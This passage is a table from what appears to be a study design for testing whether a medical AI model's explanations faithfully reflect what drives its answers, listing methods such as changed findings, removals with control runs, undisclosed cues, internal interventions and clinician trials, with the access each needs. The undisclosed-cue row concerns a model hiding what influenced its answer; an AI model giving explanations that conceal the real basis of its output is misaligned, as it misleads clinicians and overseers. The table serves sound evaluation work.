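| One decisive finding changed | Repeated questions | Yes for matched abstracts; not meaningful for patients | Yes | The same fixed version for both cases in a pair |
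| Removals with control runs | Thousands of answers with known settings | Shows which text matters, but there are no cited reasons to check | Yes, when it gives reasons | Control of the temperature, a large allowance of questions, and every explanation and vote under ensemble refinement |
| Undisclosed cue | The complete prompt and written output | Shows whether the cue changes the answer, not whether the model discloses it | Yes, when it gives reasons | Unedited output and any instructions that Google adds to the prompt |
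| Internal intervention | Weights, or a service that records and changes activations | Yes | Yes | Such a service, or staff who carry out interventions that outsiders choose |
| Clinician trial | Saved diagnoses and reasons, including wrong ones | No, because it gives no reasons | Yes, with written cases | Permission to show the output to clinicians and publish the results |
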